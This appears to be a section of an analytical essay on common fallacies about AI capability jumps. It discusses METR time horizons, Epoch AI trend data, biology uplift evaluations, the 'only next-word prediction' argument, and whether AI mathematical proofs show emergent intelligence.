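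Much of the confusion about capability jumps comes from drawing conclusions the table doesn't support. Four invalid inferences are especially common: that a surprising capability must be novel, that a reducible one must be predictable, that a smooth average rules out local jumps, and that emergence implies intelligence.

### From surprise to novelty

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner at which someone asked him whether an AI was still several years away from proving the Riemann hypothesis. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. The next morning he read that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized version of it.

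Aaronson's dinner companion had good reason to be astonished, but the models hadn't changed overnight. They had presumably finished most of the proof before dinner. An observer who dated the ability from the morning's news would be recording when they learned of it, not when the models acquired it. To find out when models became able to prove such a theorem, one would have to give earlier models the same problem, time and tools.

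### From reducibility to predictability

Even if a language model is only arithmetic, its developers don't necessarily know what it can do. GPT-4's developers had every parameter, but no one could tell from them whether the model would help people plan an attack with biological weapons. CSET describes how the RAND Corporation had groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spend hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans. The models didn't seem to help. Preparing and carrying out these trials took almost a year after GPT-4's release, and they still had limitations.

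The reverse inference fails too, because people can predict things they can't reduce to anything simpler. Sailors used tide tables long before they could explain the tides by gravity. Forecasts of AI progress mostly work the same way, by extending a pattern in past scores.

### From a smooth average to the absence of local jumps

The best-known pattern comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a range of tasks and then estimated the length of task that a model completes half the time. They call this the model's 50 percent time horizon. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons on METR's largely software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If $H_0$ is the time horizon now, the trend predicts that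 after $t$ months it will be

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{\,t/3.6}$$

which is about ten times as long after a year.

As with loss, a steady trend is compatible with sudden changes in particular abilities. If an index averages the scores on 100 tasks and one score rises from 5 to 85 percent, the index rises by only 0.8 points. Something similar seems to have happened in computer security. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted access to because of its hacking ability. Epoch found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anyone who relied on the steady average to rule out such a jump would have had about seven months less to prepare than they thought.

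Programmers have also reported jumps. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, dates one to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when testers told Anthropic that tasks that had been nearly impossible for an earlier model a few weeks before were now achievable. This is weaker evidence than a measured score, because Willison identified the turning points in hindsight. But it illustrates how a fairly even rise in ability can feel like a jump to someone whose own task has just become possible.

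The average can also depart from its trend. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend. Epoch AI also found acceleration on three of several separate measures it examined. These mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so Epoch warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

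Calling any of these changes large or small is difficult for a more general reason. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If time horizons rise from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, more than half of the total rise in hours comes in the last step, but all the steps are equal on a logarithmic scale. Lewis's objection applies less to a claim like "seven months ahead of the trend", because it measures the surprise in months. Rescaling ability wouldn't change when a model reached a score or when people had expected it to, although it could change which trend line they drew.

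Individual measurements can mislead too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with 5 for a model released ten weeks earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast already looked much too conservative, but noted that the new estimate could be anything from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, but on these figures the January forecast looks quite good, and some of the apparent increase from 5 to 12 hours may have been noise.

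Every such forecast assumes that whatever has driven progress will continue in the same way. That assumption is now doubtful, because models do part of the work of building their successors. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's study of Anthropic, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

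Steady results from safety tests don't rule out a local jump either. Anthropic had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult biological projects. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for its predecessor. Yet no plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and at calculations but often misjudged what was new or important. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model hadn't crossed Anthropic's higher risk threshold for biology. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he expects someone will eventually find a way round the models' weaknesses, producing a step change, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

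A small calculation supports that doubt. Suppose a plan works only if the literature review, the calculations and the judgement are all sound, with independent chances of 90, 90 and 10 percent. The plan then works 8 percent of the time. Improving the review and the calculations to 99 percent raises this only to 10 percent, whereas improving only the judgement to 80 percent raises it to 65 percent. Testers who score each part separately could see that poor judgement holds the model back, but they couldn't predict when a new model, or a user with a clever way of working, would supply better judgement. Mowshowitz also asks Anthropic to make clear what result would have crossed the threshold. Without that, nobody would know when to act, even with a perfect forecast of the scores.

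### "It is only next-word prediction"

Describing a language model as a next-word predictor doesn't show that it can't reason or understand, though sceptics often argue this way. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. A law student, for example, may study only to pass an exam and end up able to draft a will.

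Defenders of the models give several replies. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, points out that predicting existing text is now only the first stage of training. In a later stage, the model writes its own attempts at a task, and a program makes the text in successful attempts more likely, so the model also learns from text that nobody had written before. This point is important, but it can't be the whole answer, because GPT-3 learned to add three-digit numbers without the later stage.

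*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues instead that prediction demands more than it seems to. A crude model trained on medical notes about a disease the doctors didn't understand might predict "fever" after "cough" because the words often occur together. To predict each patient's course more and more accurately, a model would at some point need something like a theory of the disease. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board supports this. But a model might also improve by collecting local rules, so the argument gives researchers a reason to look for such a theory inside a network but doesn't prove that they will find one.

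A third reply appeals to levels of description. A person is a collection of atoms, but it would be silly to conclude from this that people can't do sums. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* applies this to prediction, arguing that a person is a predictor of the next sensation on any level where an AI is a next-token predictor, and that the AI is also something more on the levels where a person is.

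One can't conclude that a language model "only" predicts the next word, because a true description at one level can't rule out a different true description at another. When GPT-3 continues "347 + 231 =" with 578, it has predicted the next piece of text. It may have done so by adding the numbers or by recalling a memorised sum, and "next-word prediction" describes both.

But the reply doesn't establish that any particular higher-level description is true. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a huge database. We could describe that machine on several levels too, but few people would say that it understands. The claim that an AI is something more on the same levels as a person needs separate evidence, such as internal variables that represent the digits of a sum.

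Millière and Buckner regard Block's machine as a poor match for language models, which have a limited capacity to memorise and can produce text that wasn't in their training data. They take more seriously the objection that models succeed mainly on problems similar to ones they have seen, and often fail when the wording changes. That objection doesn't depend on next-word prediction, so answering it requires tests on unfamiliar problems rather than talk of levels.

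### From emergence to intelligence

On several accounts, a steel ruler's rigidity is emergent, so emergence alone does not show intelligence. Inferring intelligence from emergence is more tempting with language models, because their emergent properties include the ability to do things that people need intelligence to do. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell) therefore distinguishes emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A model has an emergent capability if it performs a task well by using new coarse-grained variables inside the network. It has emergent intelligence if it uses such variables to solve a broad range of problems, typically by adapting an idea from one field to another.

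Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell sum up intelligence as "less is more", meaning that a person explains many things with a few ideas. Their example is the inverse square law, under which an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists have used it for gravity, electric charge, sound and light. A calculator also contains efficient methods, but it cannot adapt its method for one function to do something else. A collection of calculators therefore does "more with more". In 2025 the three judged that language models had shown emergent capability at best.

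They add that people can pass on a solution in a few words. In one experiment, humans and monkeys learned pairs of symbols by trial and error, and their brain activity gradually developed a particular structure. Spoken instructions produced the same structure in humans within minutes. The three researchers write that nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. The complaint is slightly odd, since such models routinely change what they do after a sentence of instruction. Presumably, nobody had shown that the sentence reorganises a model's internal activity in a comparable way, which researchers could test.

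The mathematical results of autumn 2026 challenge their verdict more strongly. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists some of the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, including the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly outperforming a standard approximation method is NP-hard, and so probably beyond any fast algorithm. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She found that this code, a way of writing information with built-in redundancy, was neither the long code nor the short code that specialists already knew.

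Her remark is better evidence of novelty than astonishment alone would be, because she had specific alternatives to compare the proof with. But it concerns novelty in mathematics, and doesn't show when or how the model became able to invent such things. It does count against picturing a language model as a collection of calculators, since a calculator applies methods that somebody built into it and this proof needed a method that nobody had. The other results are also varied, and include a faster way to multiply matrices. It takes about $n^{9/4}$ steps for $n \times n$ matrices and, according to Aaronson, uses a completely different approach from the earlier record.

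Other features of the proofs fit the verdict of 2025 rather well. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and she still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. That length looks like "more with more", but it is a poor measure of how many ideas the proof contains, because a formal proof spells out steps a mathematician would skip. A confusing paper can also contain a simple idea. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction achieves, it gave her a reasonable statement by combining claims scattered through the paper.

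Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell could answer that a proof is only output, and that their definition concerns what happens inside the system. That would fit their view of capabilities, but it would hold language models to a standard they don't apply to people. They call mathematicians intelligent because of what they do with a few ideas, without examining anyone's neurons. By that standard, an original construction for a problem that specialists had failed to solve is substantial evidence of intelligence, and crediting language models with capability "at best" now seems too low an estimate.

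It is less clear how far this intelligence extends. Programs can check answers in mathematics, so developers can train models on it intensively. METR's November tests also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A more direct test of "less is more" would be to look for internal variables that play the same role in a model's proofs of theorems from two distant fields, as the inverse square law does for gravity and light.
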